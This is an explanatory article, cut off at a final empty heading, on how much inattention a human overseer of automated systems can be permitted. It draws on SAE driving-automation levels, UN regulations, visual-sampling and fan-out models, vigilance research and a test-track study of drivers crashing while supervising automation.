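# How much inattention a human overseer of an AI system can be permitted

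## What an overseer may be asked to do, from constant watching to being on call

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person supervises the system while it works and can step in when it goes wrong. How closely that person must watch the system varies widely, even between two cars in the same traffic jam. Under partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and may not read email. A driver using an approved system of conditional automation may read email, where the law permits, until the car signals them to take over. Fortune (2024) reported that drivers using Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system then new to the American market, could turn to other activities until an alert called them back, provided they were in heavy daytime traffic, below 40 mph, on approved freeways in California and Nevada.

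Neither driver is steering or braking, but the cars differ in what they can detect about their own performance. The first may miss an obstacle without warning the driver. The manufacturer of the second has promised that the car will detect when it is about to reach its limits and warn the driver early enough to act. Ships, aircraft, trains and AI software agents may also have an overseer, a person formally responsible for supervising the system while it works. They raise the same problem, because people cannot keep their full attention for hours on a machine that rarely fails.

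### Four grades of duty

Under the most demanding duty, the duty to watch, the overseer must continuously follow what the system does and notice failures without being told. Under a duty to respond, the overseer may stop watching but must stay able to notice a request from the system and act on it in time. An overseer on call need only be reachable and deal with a problem within minutes or hours. At the lowest level, the overseer has no duty while the system runs.

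The usual vocabulary for automation in cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere a person could drive). The levels differ in who performs which parts of the driving task, which consists of steering, controlling speed, detecting and reacting to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling.

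At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed but recognises only some of the events around it, so the driver has to watch for the rest. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all the driving within set conditions of road, speed, weather or daylight, and a person takes over when those conditions end or something breaks. A Level 4 car also handles its own failures, coming to a stable stop if necessary, so the person in the driving seat is a passenger.

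| Duty | Example in driving | What the overseer may do | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Driver at Level 2 | Glance away briefly | Hand over at once when the driver intervenes |
| Respond | Person in the driving seat at Level 3 | Read or work, but not sleep or leave | Detect its own limits and warn in time |
| On call | Remote assistant to a Level 4 fleet | Do other work between calls | Keep itself safe until help comes |
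| None | Passenger at Level 4 | Sleep | Handle every failure without the passenger |

On-call duty has no SAE level because the person on call is outside the car. SAE International gives the example of a driverless vehicle that stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle does all the driving, and a slow answer delays the passengers but does not endanger them.

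*Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes a similar arrangement in which one person oversees a fleet of vehicles without continuous monitoring. The vehicles refer difficult situations to that person but make time-critical decisions themselves. The seminar's working group on driving asked whether such a vehicle has a safe state at all, and whether it can always reach it. On-call duty depends on the answer, because if a vehicle sometimes needs a human within seconds, its overseer has a duty to respond, even from a distant office. SAE International accordingly classifies a vehicle as Level 3 if it relies even occasionally on a remote person to take over the driving.

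The levels in J3016 describe what the overseer is supposed to do, but don't show whether real people do it. Manufacturers assign a level according to what they designed the system to do, and SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could establish the level from outside. A person also keeps the assigned role while neglecting it. A driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver, and the design of a Level 3 system still relies on a user who has "improperly fallen asleep".

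J3016 also rules out levels such as 2.5. A car that can stop itself safely in most situations but not all still needs someone ready to take over, and calling it "almost Level 4" would hide that. Even so, according to WardsAuto, Mercedes-Benz is fitting the 2026 S-Class in the United States with what it calls a "Level 2++" system instead of an updated Drive Pilot. Under SAE's definitions this is still Level 2, and the driver remains fully responsible for watching.

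That substitution is part of a wider retreat. S&P Global (2026) reported that BMW is dropping its eyes-off system from the revised 7 Series. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said that demand was too weak to make Level 3 profitable. Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025. Mercedes-Benz is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, and in June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. For now, though, few drivers can buy a car that lets them stop watching the road and respond only when alerted.

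### Watching and being receptive

SAE International distinguishes monitoring from receptivity, which is the ability to turn one's attention reliably and appropriately to a stimulus when it comes. For example, a person who hears a fire alarm or a ringing telephone was probably not monitoring it. Monitoring is an activity that takes up attention for as long as it lasts, but receptivity is a state a person can be in while reading.

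At Level 2 the driver monitors both the road and the system, and must not wait for an alert. If the car fails to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead in a bend, the driver should notice and brake. SAE International does not take monitoring to require eyes on the road at every moment, since drivers of ordinary cars look away to tune a radio or read a road sign and still drive competently.

At Level 3 the person in the driving seat becomes a "fallback-ready user", who must be qualified and able to drive. The user must be receptive to requests from the car to take over and to evident vehicle failures, which may come without a request. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the user should feel it and take over. If the glass drops out of a side mirror, nobody expects the user to notice, because the loss is not apparent and does not impair the automated driving.

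A driver who must respond to the car's request to take over has to be awake, within reach of the controls and fit to drive. The car must keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. SAE International does not fix the number of seconds, and its J3016 is a vocabulary that imposes no requirements, so regulators have to decide what a manufacturer must prove before a driver may look away. UN Regulation 171, as published in the EU's law database, EUR-Lex, also draws the line between partial automation and Level 3.

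### Eyes, hands, mind and sleep

"Inattentive" covers several conditions that call for different remedies. Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, a review of experiments on conditional automation, sort them by what the person must recover before driving again:

- The senses. The eyes may be on a screen. Headphones may mask an audible warning, a risk that the review calls obvious although no experiment it covers had examined it.
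- The body. A driver may be holding a magazine or twisting round to search a bag on the back seat.
- The mind. A driver deep in a word game may look up at once and still need time to understand the traffic.
- Arousal and motivation. Monotony can make a person drowsy, and an absorbing task can make a person slow to put it down.

A task can occupy a person's eyes, hands or mind without occupying all three. Someone on a hands-free call has a busy mind but free eyes and hands, while someone playing a simple game on a tablet fixed near the windscreen is using their eyes and hands but can free both quickly. Jarosch and colleagues found that mental load had uneven effects across the studies they reviewed, and suggest that a demanding task can either hold attention away from the road or keep a bored person alert.

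Sleep and absence are more extreme forms of inattention than any of these. A drowsy person may still hear a warning but act on it poorly. A sleeping person has to wake first, and someone who has left the seat has to come back. J3016 permits neither sleep nor absence at Level 3, and this restriction marks the practical boundary between having a duty to respond and having none. A driver needs Level 3 to read but Level 4 to sleep.

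Deliberate distraction, such as reading email, also differs from drifting thoughts, which a driver does not choose and may not notice. A rule can forbid reading email, a camera may detect it, and in some cases the car can stop it. Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, built-in displays must stop showing anything unrelated to driving as soon as the car signals the driver to take over. But a driver's thoughts can drift while the eyes stay on the road and the hands on the wheel, so an overseer can obey every rule about phones and screens and still fail in the duty to watch. Banning side tasks may encourage drifting thoughts by leaving the driver with nothing to do.

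### Failures with and without a warning

How much the overseer's attention matters depends on how the system fails. The system detects and reports some failures. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 car that loses a radar sensor slows down, asks the user to take over and keeps driving for several seconds in the meantime. Other failures are unannounced, meaning that the system does not detect or report them, and only a person who is watching could catch them. A car that mistakes the pale side of a lorry for open sky gives no warning, because nothing in its data marks the moment as unusual. An AI software agent that deletes the wrong files during an apparently normal task also gives no warning. A burst tyre falls between these two kinds of failure, because the car may not report it but the jolt alerts a receptive person, who can then respond.

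In an announced failure, the car issues a takeover request, which SAE International calls a "request to intervene" and UN regulations call a "transition demand". The time budget runs from that request until it is too late to prevent harm. The takeover time runs from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the person's first deliberate action at the controls. The takeover time must be shorter than the budget by some margin, because the car takes time to stop after the person first touches the brake.

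The time a driver has to take over varies greatly with the cause. UN Regulation 157 separates planned events, such as a motorway exit known when the journey starts, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a truck. The car can give a long, early warning before an exit but may not be able to do so for a fallen load. When a collision is so close that gentle braking (below 5 metres per second squared) could not avoid it, the regulation leaves the emergency manoeuvre to the car.

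If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping. The car depends less on the driver if it can do this safely. Some Level 3 cars can pull onto a clear hard shoulder but have to stop in their lane where there is none, and a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. SAE International reserves Level 4 for systems that can reach a stable stop whenever they need to.

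None of these safeguards helps when the system fails without issuing a request, because the time budget never starts and nothing triggers the minimal-risk manoeuvre. A duty to respond is therefore only as safe as the system's ability to detect its own failures, and a driver who is reading has no independent way to check whether it has missed one.

### Oversight that lowers the chance of harm

Laws and company policies often ask for "meaningful" or "effective" human oversight. Here, oversight is meaningful if the person's presence measurably lowers the chance of harm. A person can be legally to blame for a system's failures without lowering that chance. Langer and colleagues set a stricter standard, calling oversight effective only when it reduces the risks sufficiently, and they add that no legal criterion alone can settle what is sufficient. Their seminar also proposed measuring the effect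 of oversight by comparing the system's performance with and without the overseer.

A simple formula includes both kinds of failure in that comparison. Let *a* be the share of dangerous failures that the system announces, *r* the chance that the overseer handles an announced failure in time, and *w* the chance that the overseer catches an unannounced one. The overseer prevents harm in a share *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w* of all dangerous failures. As an invented example, suppose that a system announces 90 of 100 dangerous failures and that its overseer handles 90% of those in time. An overseer who reads instead of watching would prevent harm in 81 cases, all of them announced failures. One who watches and catches half of the unannounced failures would prevent harm in 86.

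If the system announced 99 in 100 failures, the same watching would catch only one more failure in every 200. That could still be worthwhile if failures are frequent or deadly. But people sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong, and this calculation doesn't subtract any harm they cause by doing so.

Takeover experiments estimate *r*, and laboratory tests of sustained watching provide evidence about *w*. Neither can measure *a*, which is a property of the machine. Studies on ordinary roads record how drivers actually behave. Crash investigations show how drivers miss unannounced failures, but not how often an attentive driver prevented a crash. Laws and the watch rules of ships, aircraft and railways show what authorities have permitted and on what conditions. Studies of people supervising AI agents test whether any of this also applies to software.

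## Calculating how long an overseer can look away

An overseer who has a duty to watch may still look away briefly. How long they can safely do so depends on how fast the situation can change and how quickly they can correct it. Researchers have tried to calculate this time since the 1950s, first for people reading instruments and later for drivers and for people operating several robots.

### Looking often enough to follow a signal

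The human-factors researcher John Senders borrowed a theorem from communications engineering. Suppose the pointer on a dial moves irregularly, but no part of its movement is faster than *W* cycles a second, a limit engineers call the bandwidth of the signal. Readings 1/(2*W*) seconds apart are enough to reconstruct the whole movement, so an ideal observer needs 2*W* looks a second. That observer would look every ten seconds at a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.05 cycles a second, and every second at one with a bandwidth of 0.5.

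Each look also takes time. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) models the length of a look as a fixed minimum plus an amount that grows with the precision required. The share of the observer's time that one dial takes up is the length of a look multiplied by the number of looks per second. If looks last half a second, a dial with a bandwidth of 0.5 takes up half the observer's time. Two such dials take up all of it, so nobody could keep up with three.

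Real observers follow the rule only roughly. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders first had five students watch four dials for an hour a day over 30 days. Their glance rate rose by 2.44 looks a second for each unit of bandwidth, fairly close to the predicted 2. In later experiments with six dials, the figure was only 0.61, because people looked too often at the slow dials and too seldom at the fast ones. They may have forgotten what the slow dials had shown. They may also have read each pointer's speed along with its position, which would halve the looks they needed.

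Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and got results close to the original ones. They also found that whether a student looked at a dial depended on where its pointer was and how fast it was moving, and that the students did not look at regular intervals.

Senders and colleagues had already derived a rule of this kind, for an observer who only needs to know whether a signal has crossed a limit. Let *Y* be the last reading, measured from the signal's average, and let *σ* be the signal's standard deviation. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the signal's value now and its value some time later. The best prediction for that later time is *ρY*, and the error of the prediction has a standard deviation of *σ*√(1 − *ρ*²). As time passes, *ρ* falls and the error grows. The observer should look again when

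*ρY* + *zσ*√(1 − *ρ*²) = *L*

where *L* is the limit and *z* reflects the risk that the observer accepts. For a 0.1% chance that the signal is already over the limit, *z* is about 3.1. As an invented example, put the limit at two standard deviations and let the correlation decay exponentially with a time constant of ten seconds. After a reading exactly at the average, the next look is due in 2.7 seconds. After a reading halfway to the limit, it is due in 0.6 seconds. An observer who finds the signal at the limit cannot look away at all.

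This supports the common-sense view that a driver can look away for longer in the middle of an empty lane than near its edge. But the calculation works only for things that change gradually, such as lane position or the gap to the car ahead. The last reading doesn't help predict a lorry turning across the road or a sudden error in the car's perception. Automation also makes the car's movement misleadingly steady. If the car has held its lane perfectly for two hours, a driver who decides how often to look based on past movement will hardly look.

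### Driving blind for 30 metres

Senders, Kristofferson and colleagues (1967) then applied the idea to driving in *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving*. They assumed that drivers attend to the road only intermittently. Between looks, a driver becomes less certain of the car's position and of what else may be on the road, and looks again when the uncertainty passes a threshold.

To test this, the researchers fitted drivers with a visor that repeatedly blocked their view, a method called visual occlusion. *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving Revisited* (Kujala, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2016) describes four experiments, two on an interstate highway and two on a racetrack, in which the researchers controlled either the speed or the length of the blind interval. An experienced driver could keep control with views of half a second. The faster the car went, the shorter the blind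 interval had to be. Kujala and colleagues recalculated the results for one driver on the interstate and found that he covered about 30 metres blind whatever his speed, which takes one second at 67 mph and two seconds at half that speed.

Their own model explains why distance might matter more than time. Let *D* be the number of relevant events, such as bends, signs or approaching cars, per metre of road. A driver who travels at speed *V* without seeing the road for *T* seconds passes *D* × *V* × *T* events. The driver looks up when that number reaches a personal maximum, *U*. The distance driven blind, *V* × *T*, is therefore *U*/*D*, which shrinks as the road gets busier.

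Kujala and colleagues tested this in a simulator with 97 drivers, who chose both their speed and their blind intervals. The distance they drove blind varied with the demands of the road, but the time varied much less because they also adjusted their speed. Some drivers consistently drove further blind than others. Experienced drivers kept their lane better than novices over similar blind distances, but experience was not a major factor in how far drivers chose to go. The chosen distance therefore shows how far a driver is comfortable going blind, which may be further than is safe for that driver.

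The original researchers called their model a "fair approximation" of behaviour. It assumes that people limit their uncertainty by predicting what happens while they cannot see. This assumption went largely untested for decades, and Chen and Milgram (2023) noted in *Testing Senders' Visual Occlusion Model* that nobody had validated it. Occlusion also impairs a driver less than a real distraction does. A driver behind a closed visor is still thinking about the road, so 30 metres is probably generous for a driver who is thinking about an email.

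### Even an ideal observer misses failures

Investigators often blame a missed failure on complacency, meaning that the overseer trusted the machine and watched it too little. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that an investigator who wants to show complacency must work out how often an ideal observer would have looked and show that the overseer looked less often. A miss alone is not enough to show complacency, because an ideal observer with several things to watch would also miss some failures.

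People can look at only one place at a time. Senders and colleagues compared the things competing for an observer's attention to customers in a queue. While the observer deals with one, another may have to wait, and an event can come and go in the meantime. Suppose that an overseer has five screens to check and the best schedule allows a half-second look at each every five seconds. Even an overseer who follows this schedule perfectly will miss half of the events that are visible on one screen for two seconds, because they will fall entirely between looks.

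The argument sets a standard for proving complacency but doesn't rule it out. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compares people's monitoring with the best strategy according to a model, using a flight simulation in which automation handled one of several tasks. According to the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than they would have by following that strategy.

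The ideal amount of attention also depends on what it costs. An hour of watching is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm to justify the cost of the overseer's time, and the harm it can prevent is at most the hourly failure rate multiplied by the harm of one failure. If a manufacturer makes failures 100 times rarer, the amount of attention that is justified falls 100-fold, even though each failure is as deadly as before. A sensible overseer of a very reliable machine might therefore watch little and miss almost every failure. Under Moray and Inagaki's argument, this overseer would not be complacent, but people near the machine could still be harmed by the failures the overseer misses.

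### Inattention as missing information

Sampling models count how often a person looks, but in 2016 Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström, of the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute, proposed a theory based on what a driver needs to know. The theory, *Minimum Required Attention*, defines drivers as attentive if they take in enough information to meet the demands of the situation, whatever else they are doing.

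The theory addresses two faults in older definitions of inattention. Some are too strict because they count every activity unrelated to driving as inattention, even when the driver has capacity to spare. Others rely on hindsight, so a glance at the radio counts as inattention only because a child then ran into the road. In Noldus' *Attention! Drive safely*, the research group says that years of work on how long a driver can safely look away had produced no consensus on what distraction is.

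Under Kircher and Ahlström's definition, a driver who stares straight ahead while changing lanes and never checks the lane alongside may be inattentive, but one who checks the mirrors, sees an empty motorway ahead and reads a short message may not be. A rule based on looking at the road would fault the second driver instead. Gaze-tracking devices can therefore establish only part of what the definition covers.

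Medical Xpress' *How much attention do drivers need to pay?* (2016) raised the hope that, with an exact definition, inattention could be detected before an accident. This requires someone to list in advance what each situation demands of the driver. The list is fairly clear for a lane change, but much harder to write for the overseer of an automated car, who needs to know about the traffic and whether the car has recognised it. A driver may see a stationary fire engine ahead and still not know whether the car will brake for it.

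### How long a robot can be left alone

A robot's performance declines after its operator stops attending to it. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define the robot's neglect time as the time until performance falls below an acceptable minimum. In their simplest example, an operator gives a robot a compass direction, and it travels until it meets a tree or a rock, where it stops and waits. Neglect time is shorter when there are more obstacles.

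The operator then needs some time to deal with the robot, called the interaction time. Dividing the interaction time by the sum of the two times gives the share of the operator's attention that one robot takes up. The inverse is the fan-out, the number of robots that one person can run:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, it takes a quarter of the operator's time, and the fan-out is four. Olsen and Goodrich note that an ordinary car's neglect time is so short that driving takes nearly all of the driver's attention.

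Designers can raise the fan-out by lengthening the neglect time or shortening the interaction. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next rock, but the robot then gets less done. During an interaction, the operator has to choose which robot to help, work out what has happened to it, plan what it should do and express the plan as commands. Olsen and Goodrich expect that working out what has happened to the robot will probably be the largest limit on fan-out, however capable robots become. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood describe ways to measure a robot's activity time and the fan-out, and they calculate the interaction effort from these two measurements.

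The formula gives the best case, in which the robots need help one after another. In practice, some will need it at the same time. If the times in the example vary randomly around their averages (following an exponential distribution), each of the four robots will wait about 21 seconds on average for the operator to become free. Fan-out therefore suits on-call duty, where a robot that has stopped at a rock can safely wait, but not the supervision of a car that needs a driver within seconds.

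### Two clocks

For an unannounced failure, the worst case is one that begins just as the overseer looks away. The overseer finishes the glance, and only then can notice the failure, understand it and act. All of this has to happen before it is too late to prevent harm:

time looking away + time to notice, understand and act ≤ time to harm

Suppose that a car begins to drift towards a barrier and the driver has four seconds in which steering would still help. If noticing, understanding and acting take 1.5 seconds, the driver can safely look away for 2.5 seconds at a time. (These numbers, like all those in the calculations below, are invented.)

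Longer glances do not make a miss certain. If the drift is equally likely to begin at any moment, the driver will miss a share of drifts equal to

(length of glance − 2.5) / (length of glance + length of look back at the road)

A driver who glances at the road for half a second at a time would miss 45% of the drifts when looking away for five seconds between glances, and 90% when reading for 30 seconds.

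For an announced failure, the time budget replaces the time to harm, and the clock starts at the warning:

takeover time ≤ time budget

The time a driver spent reading before the warning no longer affects the calculation unless it slows the takeover. Conditional automation can therefore let a driver read for an hour, while partial automation cannot safely allow half a minute.

The average takeover time is a poor measure of safety, because harm comes from the slowest takeovers. Suppose half of all drivers take over within three seconds, but a few take much longer (a log-normal distribution with a spread parameter of 0.5). If drivers have ten seconds to take over, 0.8% of takeovers come too late. Shortening the time to seven seconds raises this to 4.5%, although the typical driver still has four seconds to spare.

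### Harm per hour

The two conditions can now go into one formula. As before, let *a* be the share of dangerous failures that the system announces. Let *f* be the number of failures per hour in which someone needs to intervene. Then

harm per hour = *f* × [*a* × P(takeover time exceeds budget) + (1 − *a*) × P(unannounced failure missed)]

where P stands for probability. The earlier formula gave the share of failures in which the overseer prevents harm. This one takes the remaining share and multiplies it by how often failures happen.

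Suppose that a system needs intervention once in 1,000 hours, so that *f* is 0.001, and that 1% of takeovers come too late. The overseer reads, and misses 90% of unannounced failures. If the system announces 99% of its failures, the result is

0.001 × (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.0000189

or one harmful event in about 53,000 hours. If it announces only half of them, the result is

0.001 × (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.000455

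or one in about 2,200 hours. The second system fails no more often than the first and its overseer is no slower, but it does about 24 times as much harm. The table adds an overseer who watches and misses only half of the unannounced failures.

| Share of failures announced | Harm per hour if the overseer reads | Harm per hour if the overseer watches |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0000189 | 0.0000149 |
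| 50% | 0.000455 | 0.000255 |

Watching reduces harm by about 20% in the first system and by 44% in the second. But the second system still causes 13 times as much harm when its overseer is watching as the first does when its overseer is reading. On these numbers, improving a system's ability to detect its own failures reduces harm far more than making its overseer watch.

The formula can also be used to estimate how much a better alarm would reduce harm. If a louder alarm halved the number of late takeovers, harm would fall by 26% in the first system but by only about 0.5% in the second, where almost all harm comes from failures that never trigger the alarm. For an overseer who reads, such failures cause most of the harm unless the alarm sounds for at least about 98.9% of failures.

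### Where the arithmetic breaks down

These results depend on *f* and *a*, and neither is easy to estimate. To be 95% confident that a system announces at least 99% of its dangerous failures, a manufacturer would have to observe about 300 failures, all of them announced. At one failure per 1,000 hours, that would take about 300,000 hours of driving. The manufacturer would also have to find the unannounced failures that did no harm, which left no warning in the car's records. A software update may change both numbers and make the old evidence irrelevant.

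The overseer knows even less, because someone who drives for an hour a day would meet a failure only about once in three years at that rate. In Senders's model, drivers look up when they become too uncertain, and after three years without a failure they would feel little uncertainty. They may then feel comfortable looking away for much longer than the failure rate justifies.

Failures also tend to happen in bad conditions. Fog may confuse a car's cameras, shorten the warning it can give and make the road harder for the driver to read. The formula holds only if its probabilities describe the conditions in which failures happen. Suppose that drivers take over late in 1% of failures in clear weather and 20% in fog, and that 30% of failures happen in fog. Drivers then take over late in 6.7% of all failures, nearly seven times the rate that a test in clear weather would suggest. For a remote overseer,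 one storm can also stop many vehicles at once, making the queue for help far longer than the fan-out formula allows for.

Takeover time runs until the driver's first deliberate action, but that action may be wrong. A driver who looks up from a book may grab the wheel within two seconds and steer towards a car in the next lane. If 5% of timely takeovers went wrong in this way, harm in the system that announces 99% of failures would rise to about 3.6 times the calculated figure. A minimal-risk manoeuvre reduces harm, because some late takeovers are harmless if the car stops safely by itself.

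The rule for a safe glance depends on a similar assumption, that a driver who looks back at the road will notice what is wrong. A driver may not notice a slow drift in half a second, especially after seeing nothing go wrong for hours. How often people miss a failure while they are watching has to be measured by experiment.

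## Laboratory tests of people watching for failures without a warning

During the Second World War, British airmen on radar patrol over the Bay of Biscay kept missing German submarines that were visible on their screens. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more as a flight went on. National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Researchers have since measured how often people miss something they are watching for, the quantity *w* in the formulas above.

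### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's *Clock Test* (1948) was a very simple version of the radar operator's job. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and the observer had to report the skip. Observers missed about 16% of the skips in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, and slightly more during the rest of a two-hour session.

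Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have found it in many other tasks. According to National Academies Press, it is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. Mackworth's observers missed about one signal in six even at the start, when they were fresh, had nothing else to do and saw a signal every couple of minutes.

A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored performance completely. In another version, observers did worse when they also had to listen for a telephone, but they improved sharply when a message came after an hour urging them to try harder. Warning observers that an aircraft was about to enter a danger zone, where they should expect more signals, had no effect. Noyes, in a history of the field, adds that feedback helped, as did amphetamines in the short term.

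### Not seeing, not reporting and not looking

An observer may catch fewer signals because they see less well, have become more reluctant to report doubtful signals, or have stopped attending for part of the time. Signal detection theory helps to separate these explanations. It assumes that the observer has some amount of evidence for a signal at every moment, and reports a signal when the evidence passes a threshold. The evidence varies at random but is higher on average when a signal is present. The difference between the average evidence with and without a signal, measured in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, written *d′*.

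In this invented example, an observer has a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold halfway between the averages. Each change below has the same effect on the share of signals the observer catches.

| Change in the observer | Signals caught | False alarms in ordinary moments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% |
| Threshold rises by half a standard deviation | 69% | 7% |
| Sensitivity falls from 2 to 1.5 | 69% | 16% |
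| Attention lapses for 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

Researchers can distinguish the explanations only by looking at false alarms, and people in these experiments usually make very few, which is one reason the argument has lasted so long. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, traces the argument to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory found a rising threshold and Jane Mackworth and Taylor found falling sensitivity. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues argued that the loss of sensitivity was largely an illusion. If false alarms are already close to zero, they can hardly fall further, so a rising threshold appears only as more missed signals, which looks like worse perception.

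Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen, and that lapses can also make sensitivity seem to fall when it hasn't. When one group reanalysed a large 2021 study with a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence for lapses instead of lost sensitivity. But Klein and Feltmate consider it unwarranted to conclude that sensitivity never falls. National Academies Press reports real perceptual losses in very demanding tasks, where signals are faint, events come quickly or the observer has to compare each event with a remembered one.

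The right remedy depends on why an overseer misses a failure. A clearer display helps someone who cannot make out the failure, but does little for someone whose mind has wandered. A camera may detect when an overseer looks away, but not when one sees something odd and decides that it is probably fine.

### Automation that behaves the same way for too long

Mackworth's observers searched for signals themselves, whereas the overseer of an automated system checks on a machine that is supposed to do the searching. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this arrangement with 40 people in a simple flight simulation, over four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored a set of gauges. The routine missed some malfunctions without any warning, which the participants were supposed to catch.

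For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it alternated between the high and low levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. In the experiment that compared the two groups, they detected about 33% of these, compared with 82% for people whose automation varied. Some of the constant routines caught only a low share of malfunctions, so the difference cannot come only from people relaxing because the automation was highly reliable.

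Even an ideal observer would have missed some failures, but one group missed far more than the other on the same tasks. In a further experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues gave people nothing to do except monitor the gauges. These participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. The effect therefore seems to have occurred only when people had other work to do at the same time, at least over sessions of this length.

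In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found complacency among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### How much performance declines in real work

Most vigilance tasks are dull by design, with one display, one kind of signal and no consequences. Researchers who used more complicated displays got conflicting results. National Academies Press describes an experiment in which Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, and their performance fell from the first signal onward. But when Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, they found little or no decline. The observers still missed signals, but about as many at the start as at the end.

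Airline pilots show the same pattern. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) observed pilots doing routine monitoring, including calling out when the aircraft reached certain altitudes. Their monitoring did not get worse over a long watch, but they missed many callouts. Other cockpit tasks kept interrupting them, and they then missed callouts. When nothing interrupted them, their minds wandered. They often saved their daydreaming for moments when it would do no harm, but when no such moment came, they daydreamed anyway and missed callouts.

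In UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?*, Schooler said the researchers were surprised by how many callouts pilots missed and how often they admitted that their minds had wandered. Casner went further than the evidence in calling watching a computer at work "incredibly trying, if not impossible" for a person to do well. The pilots made many callouts correctly, and missing a callout is a lapse in routine, which is different from failing to notice that the autopilot is about to crash the plane.

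It is therefore still unclear how large the decrement is in real work. Klein and Feltmate note that researchers need many signals and false alarms to measure sensitivity properly, but real watches have few of either. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) tries to bring laboratory testing closer to real work by combining a standard attention test with a task based on driving. However, the total number of misses matters more than the decrement when deciding how far to rely on an overseer, because one who misses a quarter of failures from the first minute is no safer than one who reaches that rate after half an hour.

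### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports crashes by drivers who were supervising automation on a test track near Gothenburg. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues then used the recordings to establish what each of the 76 drivers had done in the last seconds (*Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, 2021).

Each participant sat behind the wheel of a Volvo XC90 for half an hour while it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation so the researchers could simulate a system that almost never erred. Before the drive, participants learned from written instructions or in a classroom that they had to supervise continuously and that the car might fail to deal with things such as objects in the lane. They also knew that they could steer or brake at any time. Participants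 who looked away too long or too often got a reminder on the instrument panel. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got reminders about that too.

At the end of the half-hour, the road passed over a crest and an object, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, came into view in the lane 206 metres ahead. The vehicle in front soon hid it again, then suddenly changed lanes when the Volvo was about 60 metres, or three seconds, from the object. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

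Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28%, hit the object. With a sample of this size, the true rate for such drivers could plausibly be between 19% and 39%. All but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of the 21 who crashed, a third never put a hand on the wheel, about half never started to steer and none braked.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no visible difference to the crash rate. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed (30%), as did 12 of the 46 without it (26%). The groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but Pipkorn and colleagues also found that drivers in the hands-on group did not steer significantly earlier. Crash rates were also similar for the two objects, at 27% for the car and 28% for the bag.

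Crashing was much more clearly related to what the drivers expected the car to do. Afterwards, they rated how far they had trusted the automation to handle the situation. Of the 46 drivers with high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. Both groups noticed something at almost the same moment, typically first showing surprise about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object. But the low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them that it might not.

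Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the delay to what drivers predict the car will do. An obstacle fills more of the driver's view as the car approaches. A driver who does not expect the car to brake reacts as soon as the obstacle starts growing quickly, but one who expects braking waits longer, because the obstacle would also grow for a while if the car were about to stop. By the time the obstacle has grown more than the driver expected, there may be no room left to steer around it.

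### What gaze can and cannot show

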